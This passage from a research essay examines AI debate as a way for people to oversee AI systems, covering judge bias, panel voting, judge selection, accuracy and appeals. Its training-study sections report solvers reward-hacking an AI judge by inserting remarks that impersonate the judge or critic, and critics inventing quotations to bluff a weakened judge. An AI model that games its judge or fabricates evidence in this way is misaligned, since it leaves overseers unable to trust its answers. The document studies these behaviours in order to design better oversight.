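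Each debate concerned one of ten technologies that few people know much about. For supersonic flight, the researchers first asked people whether anyone had built an aircraft that could reliably fly faster than sound. Those who wrongly said no were more likely to get narrower questions wrong too. The debate was about one of these narrower questions, such as whether the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s or only funded research into them and then lost interest. Two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 argued the two sides, with three turns each of up to 100 words. The judges chose an answer before and after reading the debate. Roughly half of them started out believing the true answer to the general question, and half the false one.

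Debate raised accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% among the 92 people who judged alone. Among the 80 who questioned a single consultant, accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, a change well within chance, but average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100. Another 89 people read a debate about one claim and then answered a question about a related one. They were right 58.4% of the time, which suggests that what people learn from a debate may carry over to related claims, but this is not clearly better than chance.

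With only 92 judges, the 57.6% is not clearly better than a coin toss either. The nine-point difference between debate and consultancy at the end could be chance. But the judges who read debates were not guessing. Of the 38 who started with the right answer, only 4 abandoned it, while 19 of the 54 who started with the wrong answer corrected it. Guessing would have changed about half the answers in both groups.

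Overall accuracy does not show how much preconceptions affect verdicts. For that, one can compare the two groups of judges:

G = A_T − A_F,

where A_T is the accuracy of judges who start with the true general belief, and A_F is the accuracy of those who start with the false one. A large G means that the verdict depends heavily on what the judge believed beforehand. Some gap is reasonable among people, because those with the true belief may simply know more about the subject.

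The AI judges already knew most of the answers, so Carro and colleagues wrote a general belief, either true or false, into the judges' instructions. The table gives G in percentage points, calculated from the published accuracies.

| Judge | Procedure | G before | G after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | Debate | 42 | 26 | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People | Consultancy | 23 | 24 | 51.3% | 48.8% |
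| Claude Sonnet 4 | Debate | 78 | 85 | 52.3% | 50.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | Consultancy | 81 | 54 | 51.5% | 48.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | Debate | 70 | 94 | 51.5% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o | Debate | 72 | 68 | 53.8% | 60.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | Debate | 93 | 92 | 52.5% | 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Debate | 93 | 80 | 50.3% | 60.1% |

Debate reduced the effect of preconceptions on human judges but did not remove it. Those who began with the false belief went from 20% to 44% correct, which is still worse than guessing. Debate made the effect much larger for GPT-5.2. Copies with the true belief became almost perfect, while copies with the false belief went from 17% to 6% correct, so the debate seems to have reinforced whichever belief a copy started with.

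A small gap alone does not make a good judge. Consultancy cut Claude Sonnet 4's gap by a third while its accuracy fell slightly, because the model was deferring to a consultant that was wrong half the time. A judge that believed every consultant would have no gap but would also be wrong half the time.

Beliefs that come from instructions may also behave differently from beliefs that come from training. The AI judges had instructions to answer from the assigned point of view, but also to change their minds if the debate gave them strong reasons. A judge that never changed its mind may have been following the first instruction. The results were still mixed when judges had no assigned belief. GPT-5.2 improved from 84.8% to 90.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9% (possibly by chance), and the small model Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps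 most when it gives the judge information it lacks, and most of these models already had the information.

### Voting and discussion

If one judge's preconceptions can decide a debate, an obvious remedy is to appoint several judges. Some debate systems already allow this. For example, *Debate, Deliberate, Decide (D3)* (Harrasse, Bandi and Bandi, 2024) describes a system with advocates, a judge and an optional jury.

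Carro and colleagues tested voting by sorting people who had read the same debate into 72 groups of three and counting their answers. The members never met. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to more confident judges raised these figures to 45.8% and 65.3%.

This was the best result of any procedure in the study, but most of it was probably due to the debate. Single judges in a largely overlapping sample were right 61.3% of the time after reading, so taking a vote added only about one point, and weighting the votes about four. Weighting helped because more confident people were more often right, with those who rated their confidence at 85 or more being right 75% of the time. Weighting by confidence would be risky with AI judges, since the ones with a false belief were more confident when they were wrong.

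In another experiment, people discussed the debate in small groups for three to ten minutes, with a coordinator who encouraged everyone to take part. Discussion did not improve their accuracy, which went from 63.0% to 62.2%, but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71.

The accuracy of an AI panel can depend heavily on the choice of a single judge. When three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 voted after a debate, the majority was right 95% of the time if two of the three had the true belief, and 12% of the time if two had the false one. With seven judges split four to three, the figures were 92% and 21%. Across both panel sizes, voting after the debate was slightly more accurate than voting before it, but the difference could be due to chance.

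Forcing the three copies to agree made them less accurate. The majority was right in 49.0% of panels before discussion, and the agreed verdict was right in 44.0%. Nearly all the drop came from panels where most judges had the true belief, whose accuracy fell from 93% to 82%. Part of the drop may come from the scoring, which counted the 4.1% of panels that never agreed as wrong. But having to agree also made judges conform more, as those in the minority changed their answer 54% of the time when the panel had to agree and 25% of the time when it did not.

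Discussion without forced agreement helped panels of seven judges drawn from five different models, each with its own persona, which improved from 58.3% to 64.3%. Panels of seven copies of one model fell from 50.9% to 48.1%. In the mixed panels, minority judges who were wrong switched to the majority view more often than those who were right (28% against 11%). Among the copies, minority judges who were right switched more often (17% against 9%).

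The gain is smaller than it looks, because the mixed panels were right 61.3% of the time before reading the debate, and reading it lowered their accuracy by three points. The personas varied in religion, race, gender, disability and politics, so the benefit could come from the personas or from the different models. Carro and colleagues also did not have mixed panels vote, so we can't tell from this study whether discussing the debate works better than counting votes.

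### Why nine judges can count as two

The usual argument for large panels is Condorcet's jury theorem (1785). If each judge is right 60% of the time and they err independently, a majority of three is right 65% of the time and a majority of nine 73%. But if each judge is right only 40% of the time, those figures fall to 35% and 27%. Adding judges strengthens whatever tendency they already have, and a shared preconception can easily push each judge's accuracy below 50%.

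The theorem also needs judges who make different mistakes. Let σ² be the variance of a single judge's errors and ρ the error correlation, meaning how far two judges tend to be wrong on the same cases. The average of K judges then has the variance

σ² × (1 + (K − 1)ρ) / K.

The average of n fully independent judges has the variance σ²/n. Setting the two equal and solving for n shows how many independent judges the panel is worth:

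effective votes = K / (1 + (K − 1)ρ).

With nine judges and ρ = 0.44, this gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.44) = 9 / 4.52, or about 2 independent judges. Adding more judges hardly helps, because a hundred would count as 2.2, and no panel with that correlation can exceed 1/ρ, or about 2.3. Reducing the correlation helps much more. At ρ = 0.2, nine judges count as 3.5.

The value of 0.44 comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), in which nine models from seven families chose the better of two responses. In Kohli's main test, the models instead read 1,000 pairs of sentences and said whether the first implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. A label counted as correct if it matched the most common choice of 100 human annotators. In this test ρ was 0.39, which makes the panel worth 2.2 votes.

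The panel's majority was right on 72.0% of the pairs, and the best single judge on 71.8%. When Kohli simulated judges with the same error rates but independent errors, the majority was right about 94% of the time. On the preference task and two further sets of sentences, the best judge beat the panel by 2.5 to 6.5 points, but a developer needs an answer key to identify that judge.

Small models give a similar result. In *SLMJURY*, Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026) gave sixteen small models the correct answers and had them mark solutions to mathematics, science and general reasoning problems. The best of ten three-judge juries was right 89.61% of the time, and the best single judge was right 89.55% of the time. When the judges criticised one another's verdicts and revised their own, every group did worse than its strongest member alone.

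Judges from different companies may not be independent. In Kohli's main test, the average correlation was 0.44 between judges from the same family and 0.39 between judges from different ones. The most correlated pair was Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, at 0.60. Asking the models to reason step by step raised the average correlation. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are worth four to six independent votes. The comparison somewhat favors people, because the correct label was defined as the one most people chose.

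These correlations were also measured on material that nobody wrote to fool the judges. But training rewards debaters for winning, and an argument that exploits a mistake all the judges share wins over the whole panel at once. The effective number of votes could therefore fall during training, so a developer would need to keep measuring it.

A large panel may look fairer than it is. Kohli's nine judges all gave the same label to 319 of the 1,000 pairs and were wrong on 9.1% of those. Independent judges would have been wrong on about 0.02%. A patient who learns that nine AI judges unanimously approved a transplant policy will probably find that more persuasive than they should, because the nine votes provide only two votes' worth of evidence.

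A developer cannot calculate ρ for a moral question, because without an answer key there are no errors to compare. The developer can observe only how often the judges agree, which is hard to interpret. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) reports that an AI jury was unanimous in only 38.3% of its decisions on 60 debates. The paper leaves the jury out of its main findings, partly because there were no expert verdicts to check it against. Frequent disagreement does not prove that judges are independent. Kohli's judges were unanimous even less often, though on a task with three possible labels. A developer could estimate ρ from factual debates on a related subject, such as kidney survival rates, and hope that it is similar for the moral question.

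### Ways of choosing judges

The choice of judge may matter less in debate than in consultancy. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* reports that human judges' performance varied less from person to person in debate. Part of that difference may be luck, since some judges got more dishonest consultants than others. However, Carro and colleagues' panels of AI judges show that the choice of one judge can decide most verdicts, so the method of selection still needs some care.

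The simplest method is to use one judge for everything, as Kenton and colleagues did in their 2026 training runs. Any preconception the judge has then affects every verdict, and the debaters have time to learn it. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, list biased judgement among five bottlenecks in human supervision of AI, and using a single permanent judge makes this bottleneck as severe as possible.

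*Random draw.* Drawing a new judge for each debate makes it harder for debaters to tailor their arguments to the judge. It also makes verdicts less consistent, because two hospitals with the same question may get judges with opposite views. Drawing several judges at once helps if most of the pool is free of the preconception. If a share q of the pool has the preconception and would vote accordingly, the chance that such judges form a majority on a random panel of three is 3q² − 2q³. When q is 0.3, the preconception decides 22% of verdicts, compared with 30% under a single judge. When q is 0.6, it decides 65%, compared with 60%. Carro and colleagues drew the models for their mixed panels at random but did not compare them with panels chosen another way.

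Drawing judges at random also makes it harder to choose them for the verdict they will give. Dewan's *When Consensus Acquits* describes two ways to capture a court. Someone can force the judges to agree, or pack the bench with enough sympathetic judges to control the outcome while the others dissent. Dewan's defence against forced agreement is to treat consensus as a warning sign and refuse to convict on it. A packed bench needs a different defence because its public disagreements make it look independent. An AI developer who writes the judges' instructions and picks the models could do either, perhaps without meaning to. A random draw prevents packing only if someone other than the developer has checked the pool of judges.

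*Screening for prior views.* Courts question potential jurors and dismiss those who admit to a fixed opinion. This relies on jurors recognizing their own bias, and psychologists have found that people notice bias more readily in others than in themselves. An AI judge is easier to examine, since a developer can ask it the same question a hundred times in different words before the debate. It is less clear which judges to exclude. On a factual question, the developer would need to know the answer to tell which prior views are false. On the transplant question, most people who know the subject have an opinion, so excluding judges with opinions might leave a panel that has never thought about it.

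Carro and colleagues screened their judges to balance the two beliefs, not to exclude anyone. Their design suggests a check similar to an order swap. A developer can give the same debate to two panels that differ only in the deciding member's initial view. If the verdict changes, the choice of that member determined it, not the arguments. The three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 would do badly on this check. Their majority was right in 95% of debates with one panel and 12% with the other, so the verdict must have changed in at least 83% of them. The check doesn't require an answer key, so it would also work for moral questions.

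Excluding judge models that are related to the debaters is like a human judge stepping aside because a cousin is in the case. Awuni and colleagues' results support exclusion when the debaters come from different families. They also found that changing which families were on a panel altered 18.5% of outcomes, compared with a panel that represented all four equally. But Kohli's correlations show that exclusion does little to stop judges from making the same mistakes as each other. Carro and colleagues used both related and unrelated judges, but their results cannot show whether exclusion helps because both debaters were copies of the same Claude model.

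Exclusion may also leave only a less capable judge. Kenton and colleagues tested the effect of this by deliberately weakening their judge. Its verdicts became much less reliable when it saw only a solution and a critique. But when the solver could also reply to the critique, training with the weakened judge produced a solver nearly as accurate as one trained with the normal judge and no reply. A developer might therefore be able to use a weaker but unrelated judge by making the debate one turn longer.

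*Vetoes.* Letting each side veto judges removes the extremes of a pool but cannot correct a pool that leans one way overall. In American jury trials, each side can remove a limited number of potential jurors without giving a reason, and some debating tournaments let teams strike judges from a list. Suppose nine judges have leanings from −4 (strongly against ranking patients by expected years of life) to +4 (strongly in favour), one at each whole number. If each side strikes the three judges most hostile to it, −1, 0 and +1 remain. If the pool runs from 0 to 8 instead, the same procedure leaves 3, 4 and 5, all of whom favour the ranking.

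Vetoes may also remove the best judges. If nine judges have no leanings and differ only in skill, a debater with the true answer will strike the three worst, and one with the false answer will strike the three best. To use a veto well, a debater has to know something about each judge, and it can use the same knowledge to tailor its arguments. Models in Carro and colleagues' 2025 debates similarly often picked their side to suit the judge.

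Neither Kenton and colleagues nor Carro and colleagues included vetoes in their 2026 experiments. A developer who tried them might do better to give them to parties with a stake in the verdict, such as the hospital and a patients' association, and to keep the choice of judge secret from the debaters. A veto would give patients some say in who judges.

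## Accuracy: whether the verdict rests on good information

An impartial panel can still reach a bad verdict if the debaters give it poor information. Leventhal's accuracy rule is about how well informed a decision is, but researchers who test AI debate usually use "accuracy" to mean how often the judge picks the right answer.

Good information usually leads to right answers, but not always. A hospital may choose a transplant policy using the best survival figures available, and a later study may show that the figures were wrong. The hospital would have followed Leventhal's rule and still made a mistake. A judge can also be right for bad reasons. In the mathematics debates that Kenton and colleagues used for training in 2026, the judge had to decide only whether the solver's final answer was correct, so it was supposed to side with a solver that reached the right answer through two errors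 that cancelled out.

That instruction is reasonable when the experimenter has an answer key. Nearly all the experiments have had one, so they provide only indirect evidence about the transplant question.

### Judges who had not read the story

Debate's early successes came mainly from experiments in which the debaters had information the judge lacked. Michael and colleagues used questions about science fiction stories. The debaters, mostly students from a university debate team, could read the whole story, while the judge saw only their arguments and short quotations. Each debater could quote at most 250 characters per turn, from stories that averaged 27,700 characters. Judges were right 84% of the time after a debate and 74% after talking to a consultant. In 46% of the debates that judges got wrong, the debater with the right answer had missed an important argument or passage. When GPT-4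 replaced the human debaters, debate did no better than consultancy.

*Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* had better results with AI debaters on the same kind of question. Software marked every quotation that matched the story, so a debater could not pass off an invented one as genuine.

| Judge | No help | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI models | 48% | 54% | 76% |
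| People | 60% | 78% | 88% |

When the researchers selected more persuasive arguments, judges became more accurate in debate and less accurate in consultancy.

Part of this benefit may come from search, because two opponents searching the same story will find most of the passages that matter. In 2024, Kenton and colleagues also tried debates on mathematics, coding and logic, where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. Debate did not consistently beat a judge answering alone on these tasks. A debate on kidney policy falls in between, because the debaters may know studies that the judge has not read, but people would still disagree after reading them all.

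Since then, researchers have begun to train models to debate. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reported the first clear success with training, on the same kind of reading question. Earlier attempts at training debaters had not made judges significantly more accurate. Studies in 2026 also found gains when the judge could see the whole problem.

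### Training a solver with a critic

When an AI judge's verdicts serve as training rewards, the model in training may learn to fool the judge instead of doing the task better, a problem called reward hacking. In August 2026, Kenton and colleagues published a test of whether a critic can prevent it. They trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model on competition mathematics problems and kept the judge, the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, fixed during training. The judge could solve 66.7% of the test problems by itself. The larger model started slightly below that level but soon surpassed it.

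In some runs the judge read only the solution, and in others it also read a critique that the same model wrote as critic. For comparison, the team trained one more model with a program that checked each final answer against the answer key, so there was no judge to fool. In the runs with a judge, the team used the key only to measure the results.

Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained remarks that impersonated the judge or an imaginary critic. One problem concerned a boss who puts letters 1 to 9 on a secretary's pile in order during the day. The secretary always types the top letter, and letter 8 is finished by lunch. How many typing orders are possible for the afternoon? The solver reasoned that each of letters 1 to 7 is either still on the pile or not,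 which gives 2⁷ = 128. This assumes that letter 9 always comes first after lunch. But the secretary may have typed it already, or it may arrive at any point while the secretary works down the pile. If k of the first seven letters remain, letter 9 has k + 1 possible places, plus the case in which it is already done. The right answer is therefore

Σ C(7, k) × (k + 2) = 704,

where C(7, k) is the number of ways to choose k letters from seven and the sum runs from k = 0 to 7. The judge went through the solver's steps, missed the assumption and accepted 128. The solution also included a comment, written as if by the critic, that the critic could find no flaws.

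A real critic can point out such an assumption. In one debate, the critic explained in fewer than 100 words that the solver's answer depended on a value that could never occur, and the judge agreed after checking.

To track how well the judge told correct solutions from wrong ones, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient,

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

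Here TP is the number of correct solutions the judge accepts and FN the number it rejects, while FP is the number of wrong solutions it accepts and TN the number it rejects. A perfect judge scores 1 and a guessing judge scores about 0. Suppose 75 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge accepts 70 of those and 10 of the wrong ones, for a score of 0.58. If the solver becomes more persuasive but no better at mathematics, the judge may accept all 75 correct solutions and 20 of the 25 wrong ones. The solver's average reward then rises from 0.80 to 0.95, while the judge's score drops to 0.40. The runs without a critic followed this pattern, but with a critic the judge's score held steady for much longer.

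Simpler remedies did not work. When the judge had to choose between two solutions, the solver learned to fool it even faster. Making the solver write in short numbered steps lowered its accuracy. Using a critic that did not train alongside the solver was no better than using no critic, or was worse.

### How much of the gap the critic closed

| Training method | Peak accuracy on test problems | Lower end of the 95% interval |
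|---|---|---|
| Judge reads the solution only | 72.63% | 71.74% |
| Judge also reads a critique | 74.74% | 73.69% |
| Program checks the answer | 77.30% | 75.85% |

Answer checking shows roughly how well the model could do with perfect rewards. The share of the gap that the critic recovered is

(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 ≈ 0.45.

Out of 1,000 problems, answer checking would yield about 47 more correct answers than the judge alone, and the critic gets 21 of them.

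The 45% is rough because small errors in the peaks change it a lot. Assuming the other figures are right, the critic recovers 66% of the gap if answer checking really peaks at 75.85%, and 23% if debate really peaks at 73.69%. Even these intervals are probably too narrow, since they treat repeated attempts at the same problem as independent. There was also only one training run with answer checking, compared with three without a critic and four with a critic.

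With a critic, accuracy levelled off near its peak instead of falling, which matters more than the two extra points. A developer needs an answer key to know when accuracy starts to fall and so when to stop training, but with a critic the exact stopping point mattered much less. Training was slower, because the team cut the learning rate to a quarter to keep the two roles stable and only about half of each batch trained the solver.

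### Why the critic had a word limit

In early trials without a length limit, the critic wrote longer and longer critiques and won almost every time, because the judge tended to believe whoever wrote more. Kenton and colleagues report in their own summary of the work that the solver's accuracy collapsed. If the critic wins whether the solution is right or wrong, the solver has no reason to be right. The critic also has an advantage because it sees the solution before it writes, while the solver has to prepare for any possible attack.

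The team therefore tried limits of 50, 100 and 150 words and reduced the critic's reward when it exceeded them. This kept the game balanced, although at 150 words the critic became more aggressive, used bold text and sometimes dominated.

Limiting length removes one threat to accuracy but creates another, because it also limits information. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that a short critique may leave out the explanation a judge needs to understand a subtle error. This seems to do little harm on their problems, since peak accuracy was similar under all three limits, but it could do much more in the transplant debate. A critic can say in one sentence that hospitals which turn away frail patients report better survival, but might need several pages to show how far this distorts a particular set of figures.

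Even with enough space, a critic may fail to convey good information to the judge. In a separate experiment, Kenton and colleagues used the answer key to train the critic while keeping the solver fixed. The critic learned to label solutions well when rewarded for correct labels, but improved only slowly when rewarded for convincing the judge of the correct label. It could evidently recognise errors that it could not convince the judge of. They suspect that the judge's verdicts were too hard to change, or too erratic, for the critic to learn from.

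### An extra turn for a weaker judge

Kenton and colleagues weakened their judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its written response to fewer than 50 words, so it could hardly solve the problems itself. The critic then learned to invent quotations from the solution or falsely claim that the solver had misread the question, and the judge usually believed it.

Letting the solver reply to the critique repaired much of the damage. The mathematics influenced the judge again, even though both debaters were now using capital letters and accusations. The judge's reliability started lower than the normal judge's had in debates without a reply, but it declined at about the same rate, and the solver ended up nearly as accurate. The reply didn't help with the normal judge, so its benefit seems to come from exposing bluffs that a stronger judge would catch without it.

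One experiment shows especially clearly that a solver can learn to give right answers even when the judge gets bad information. Using the weakened judge, the researchers told the solver to give wrong answers and the critic to lead the judge to wrong verdicts. The solver soon learned to ignore its instruction, because correct solutions won more often. The critic kept inventing errors. The judge was less reliable than in ordinary debates, but the solver's peak accuracy was about the same.

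Training can therefore produce accurate answers from debates that are full of false statements. A developer who discards the debates afterwards may not mind. But if a hospital gives patients a transcript to justify its transplant policy, the transcript has to be accurate too.

### Judges who follow the critic

In May 2026, Elasky and colleagues reported results on programming problems and logic puzzles for five pairings, each with a stronger model as solver and critic and a weaker one as judge. The critics had no training in debate and could agree with the solver. Debate beat consultancy in three pairings, where the judge accepted 7 to 10 percentage points fewer of the wrong solutions. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and when the judge checked the critic's claims instead of summarising them.

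In June, *When does debate help a weak judge?*, by Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, added mathematics. Its main measure is macro-F1. F1 combines how often the judge is right when it calls a solution correct with the share of correct solutions it recognises. Macro-F1 averages this figure with the equivalent figure for wrong solutions, so it penalises a judge that calls every solution correct. In one pairing, such a judge would be right 60.8% of the time but have a macro-F1 of only 0.378.

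| Task | Debating model and judge | Solution only | Solution and solver's defence | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logic | Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | 0.719 | 0.766 | 0.906 |
| Logic | Claude Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | 0.621 | 0.615 | 0.773 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.661 | 0.692 | 0.833 |
| Code | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.789 | 0.777 | 0.791 |
| Code | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.729 | 0.741 | 0.739 |
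| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | 0.641 | 0.535 | 0.690 |
| Mathematics | gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | 0.750 | 0.682 | 0.746 |
| Mathematics | Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.575 |

Elasky and colleagues count five successes out of eight because they compare debate with the solver defending its own solution. Debate does less well when compared with showing the judge the solution alone. In mathematics, the solver's defence made all three judges less accurate, so some of debate's apparent gain only makes up for that loss. With gpt-oss, a judge that read only the solution did as well as one that read the whole debate. The gain for the larger Qwen pair on code also depends on the judge's instructions, since a simpler prompt cut it from 14.0 to 7.3 points.

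Better verdicts do not prove that the judges weighed the arguments. On code, the Qwen3.5-35B judge recognised 87.5% of the solutions it should have when the critic was right, but only 46.6% when the critic was wrong. Some of this drop is probably because problems that mislead the critic are also harder for the judge, but the researchers conclude that the judge was "likely just rubber stamping" the critic, despite being told to check the solution itself. In the May study, reviewers who read a sample of transcripts had reported that this judge did its own checking for 98% of its correct verdicts in full debates, but that figure excludes its wrong verdicts.

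Relying on a good critic doesn't necessarily violate Leventhal's rule, which allows for informed opinion. People follow their doctors' advice without repeating the tests. But the judge needs some reason to think the critic is reliable, and on policy questions nobody has a record of right and wrong answers to judge that by. A judge who simply agrees with the critic is leaving the decision to the critic.

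Rebuttals made almost no difference in these experiments. In the pairings where debate helped, the judge gave the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases whether or not it read anything after the critic's opening. An extra turn did help in Kenton and colleagues' training runs, where the critic had learned to bluff a weakened judge. The two results are consistent, because an untrained critic that is free to agree gives the solver much less to rebut.

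### The same facts with different rhetoric

Presentation can also sway judges away from good information. In the detective-story experiment by Liu and colleagues, AI models rewrote one side's speeches using rhetoric designed to exploit known biases in human judgement. The story's facts stayed the same, and the debaters were not allowed to invent any. The rewritten side sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect. Across the 369 participants, the rhetoric shifted verdicts towards the side using it by an average of 8.6 percentage points (95% interval 2.9 to 14.2). If two accusations were otherwise equally convincing, the side with the rhetoric would win about 59% of the time.

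This result does not show how much rhetoric matters in an ordinary debate, because Liu and colleagues selected the debates for its effect. They first tried each rewritten debate on six AI models, and kept it only if at least one model moved towards the rewritten side and none moved away. No technique had a statistically significant effect by itself, though the estimates were all in the same direction. The researchers also told the debaters what rhetoric to use, so the experiment cannot show whether models would discover it in training. Only one side used rhetoric at a time. If both did, the effects might partly cancel, but more of the verdicts would then depend on which debater was better at rhetoric.

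Among participants who explained their choices, those who focused on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others. The first group may have read more carefully, or their stories may have contained better clues. Still, it would be easy to test whether judges do better when they have to name their evidence before giving a verdict.

### What accuracy can mean in the transplant debate

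When debaters argue about whether a hospital should rank patients by expected years of life, nobody has a known correct answer to check the verdict against, but many of the debaters' claims are either true or false.

A debater may claim, for instance, that most published studies show a gain in total years of life. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* gives a way to test this kind of claim without reading every study. Suppose the debater lists two thirds of the studies as good support, when in fact no more than half are. At least one sixth of all the studies must then be on the list wrongly. If the opponent picks a study from the list at random, the chance of hitting a bad one is at least

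(1/6) / (2/3) = 1/4.

After ten independent picks, the chance of missing every error is (3/4)¹⁰, or about 6%. If the debater had listed only 50 studies out of 99, a single error could overturn the majority, and the opponent might have to check all 50 to find it. Under the proposed rules, a debater whose case is this fragile loses.

A judge can also check inferences. Older patients live fewer years after a transplant than younger ones, but this does not show that they gain fewer years from it, because they also live fewer years on dialysis. The judge can reject that inference without taking a view on age and fairness.

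Completeness is harder, because a judge cannot see an argument that nobody made. A developer could adapt a method that ecologists use to estimate animal populations. Suppose one debate raises 8 relevant considerations, a separate debate raises 10, and 5 of them appear in both. If the two debates were independent samples, there would be about 8 × 10 / 5 = 16 relevant considerations in all. Together the debates raised 13, so roughly three are missing. Copies of one model tend to raise the same considerations, which makes the overlap too large and the estimate too low. The method can therefore show that a debate is incomplete, but an estimate that little is missing is only weak evidence that the debate is complete.

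What remains is the weighing. Imagine both debaters agree that the ranking would add 400 years of life in total and make older patients wait 600 years longer between them. Let w be the number of years of life that someone would give up to spare patients one year of waiting. That person should prefer the ranking if

400 > 600 × w, or w < 0.67.

Better research can correct the 400 and the 600, but it can't determine w. If each estimate could be off by 10%, the threshold could lie anywhere between 360/660 = 0.55 and 440/540 = 0.81. A w of 0.7 falls within that range, so the right verdict for someone who holds it depends on errors in the data. A judge could report the threshold and its range instead of a recommendation, leaving the choice of w to people who can argue about it openly. That verdict would be more accurate in Leventhal's sense, because the judge would claim no more than the information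 supports.

The theory of debate does not cover w. Like earlier theoretical work, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* represents human judgement as an oracle, a function that returns a fixed yes or no to every question. This is a simplification for a question about survival rates, but it is false for w, because two well-informed people can give different answers.

There is a little evidence on how well AI debaters present values to a judge. In *Value-Rich, Differently Organized* (2026), 120 judges from university debate teams rated debates without knowing whether people or AI models had produced them. The best AI debates scored 6.01 out of 7 for how clearly they expressed values. But when the judges compared a human debate with an AI debate on the same topic, they said the human one kept to a central value better 74% of the time. A judge reading an AI debate on kidneys might therefore find many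 values clearly stated but get little help weighing them against each other. The ratings measure how the debates came across, so they do not show that either kind led to better decisions.

### From mathematics to policy

The danger of reward hacking probably carries over to other subjects. When Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of their problems, the solver's ability to convince the judge transferred to new problems better than its mathematical skill did. They suggest that an AI judge's weaknesses are much the same from one question to the next. A solver doesn't need mathematics to impersonate the judge, so it could do the same in an argument about kidneys.

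A critic is less certain to offer the same protection. The judge in the mathematics study could solve two thirds of the problems by itself, so it could often check the critic's claims independently. No judge can work out the right transplant policy and compare the critic's claims with it. Kenton and colleagues expect persuasive or flattering arguments to be much harder to tell from sound ones on subjective questions.

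An answer key also helped the researchers design the debate. They could tell that unlimited critiques were harmful because accuracy collapsed. In a transplant debate, which has no answer key, a critic that defeated every proposal might seem to have high standards. Elasky and colleagues recommend testing whether the critic is better than the judge at spotting wrong answers before anyone relies on debate, and that test also needs a key.

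For tasks without a known correct answer, Kenton and colleagues suggest using a more powerful AI judge, kept out of training, as a stand-in for the truth. This could work for a research report, where a more capable judge would probably notice more errors. For the value of w, this method would measure only how closely the trained model agrees with the stronger one, and greater capability does not give a model better grounds for choosing w on the patients' behalf.

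Debates on controversial subjects don't fill the gap either. In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) consider debate promising for contested domains, but a controversial claim can still have a right answer. The questions on which human judges improved in Carro and colleagues' 2026 study were also factual.

A developer could get closer by testing the debate design on questions about kidneys that do have answers, such as whether a survival model holds up in a new group of patients. The developer could use these tests to settle the word limits, the number of turns and the choice of critic, then keep them for the policy debate. If the judge cannot tell good survival statistics from bad ones, the developer has little reason to trust its verdict on a policy that depends on them. Success on these tests would support relying on the judge's findings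 of fact, but not on its choice of w.

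## Correctability: rebuttals, appeals and later correction

Even a debate design that does well on test questions will produce some wrong verdicts. Under Leventhal's correctability rule, there should be a way to change them. In AI debate, correction can happen at three points. A *rebuttal* comes before the verdict, when one debater answers the other. An *appeal* comes after the verdict, when someone asks for a new one on the same question. *Later repair* changes the judge, the rules or the trained model to improve future answers, even if the old verdict stands.

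In the holiday debate, Bob's reply about the expedited passport was a rebuttal. If the judge had ruled before Bob made it, Bob would have had to appeal.

### Most debates end with the verdict

Standard debate designs have detailed rules for rebuttals and usually none for appeals. Michael and colleagues instructed their AI debaters to answer a challenge or explain to the judge why it didn't matter. A debater could give up a smaller claim but never its answer. Once the judge ended the debate and assigned a probability to each answer, no one could reopen the debate. The 2026 study by Carro and colleagues had no appeal stage either.

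Some rules also limit when a rebuttal counts. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* treated an argument that the opponent ignored as conceded, and told the judge to give less weight to a final speech that answered an early argument for the first time. This encourages prompt replies, but a debater that notices a false survival figure late gets little credit for exposing it. Rebuttals can't fix a mistake in the verdict, such as a misread statistic, because the debaters have finished by then.

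### AI courts with an appeal round

The clearest examples of an appeal round come from simulated courts. Kang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Multimodal Multi-Agent Empowered Legal Judgment Prediction*, built a system of AI agents that predicts the outcomes of Chinese criminal cases. It works as follows:

1. A junior judge extracts the main facts. A senior judge checks them against the case text and writes a summary.
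2. An assistant looks up relevant laws, charges and earlier cases.
3. The chief judge decides which laws apply, the charge and the length of the sentence.
4. The defendant accepts this judgment or objects. An objection counts only if it differs enough from the judgment and the case text supports it.
5. A lawyer turns the valid objections into an appeal, adding laws that support them.
6. The system scores the appeal. If the score reaches a threshold, the chief judge repeats the first two steps with the appeal and the first judgment as extra material, then gives a final judgment. Otherwise the first judgment stands.

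No prosecutor argues against the defendant, and only the defendant can appeal, so this is not quite a debate. An appeal's score is the average of the scores of all its arguments. If the threshold is 0.5, an appeal with a single argument that scores 0.9 succeeds, but adding four arguments that score 0.3 each lowers the average to 0.42 and the appeal fails. One serious error should be enough to reopen a case, however weak the other complaints are.

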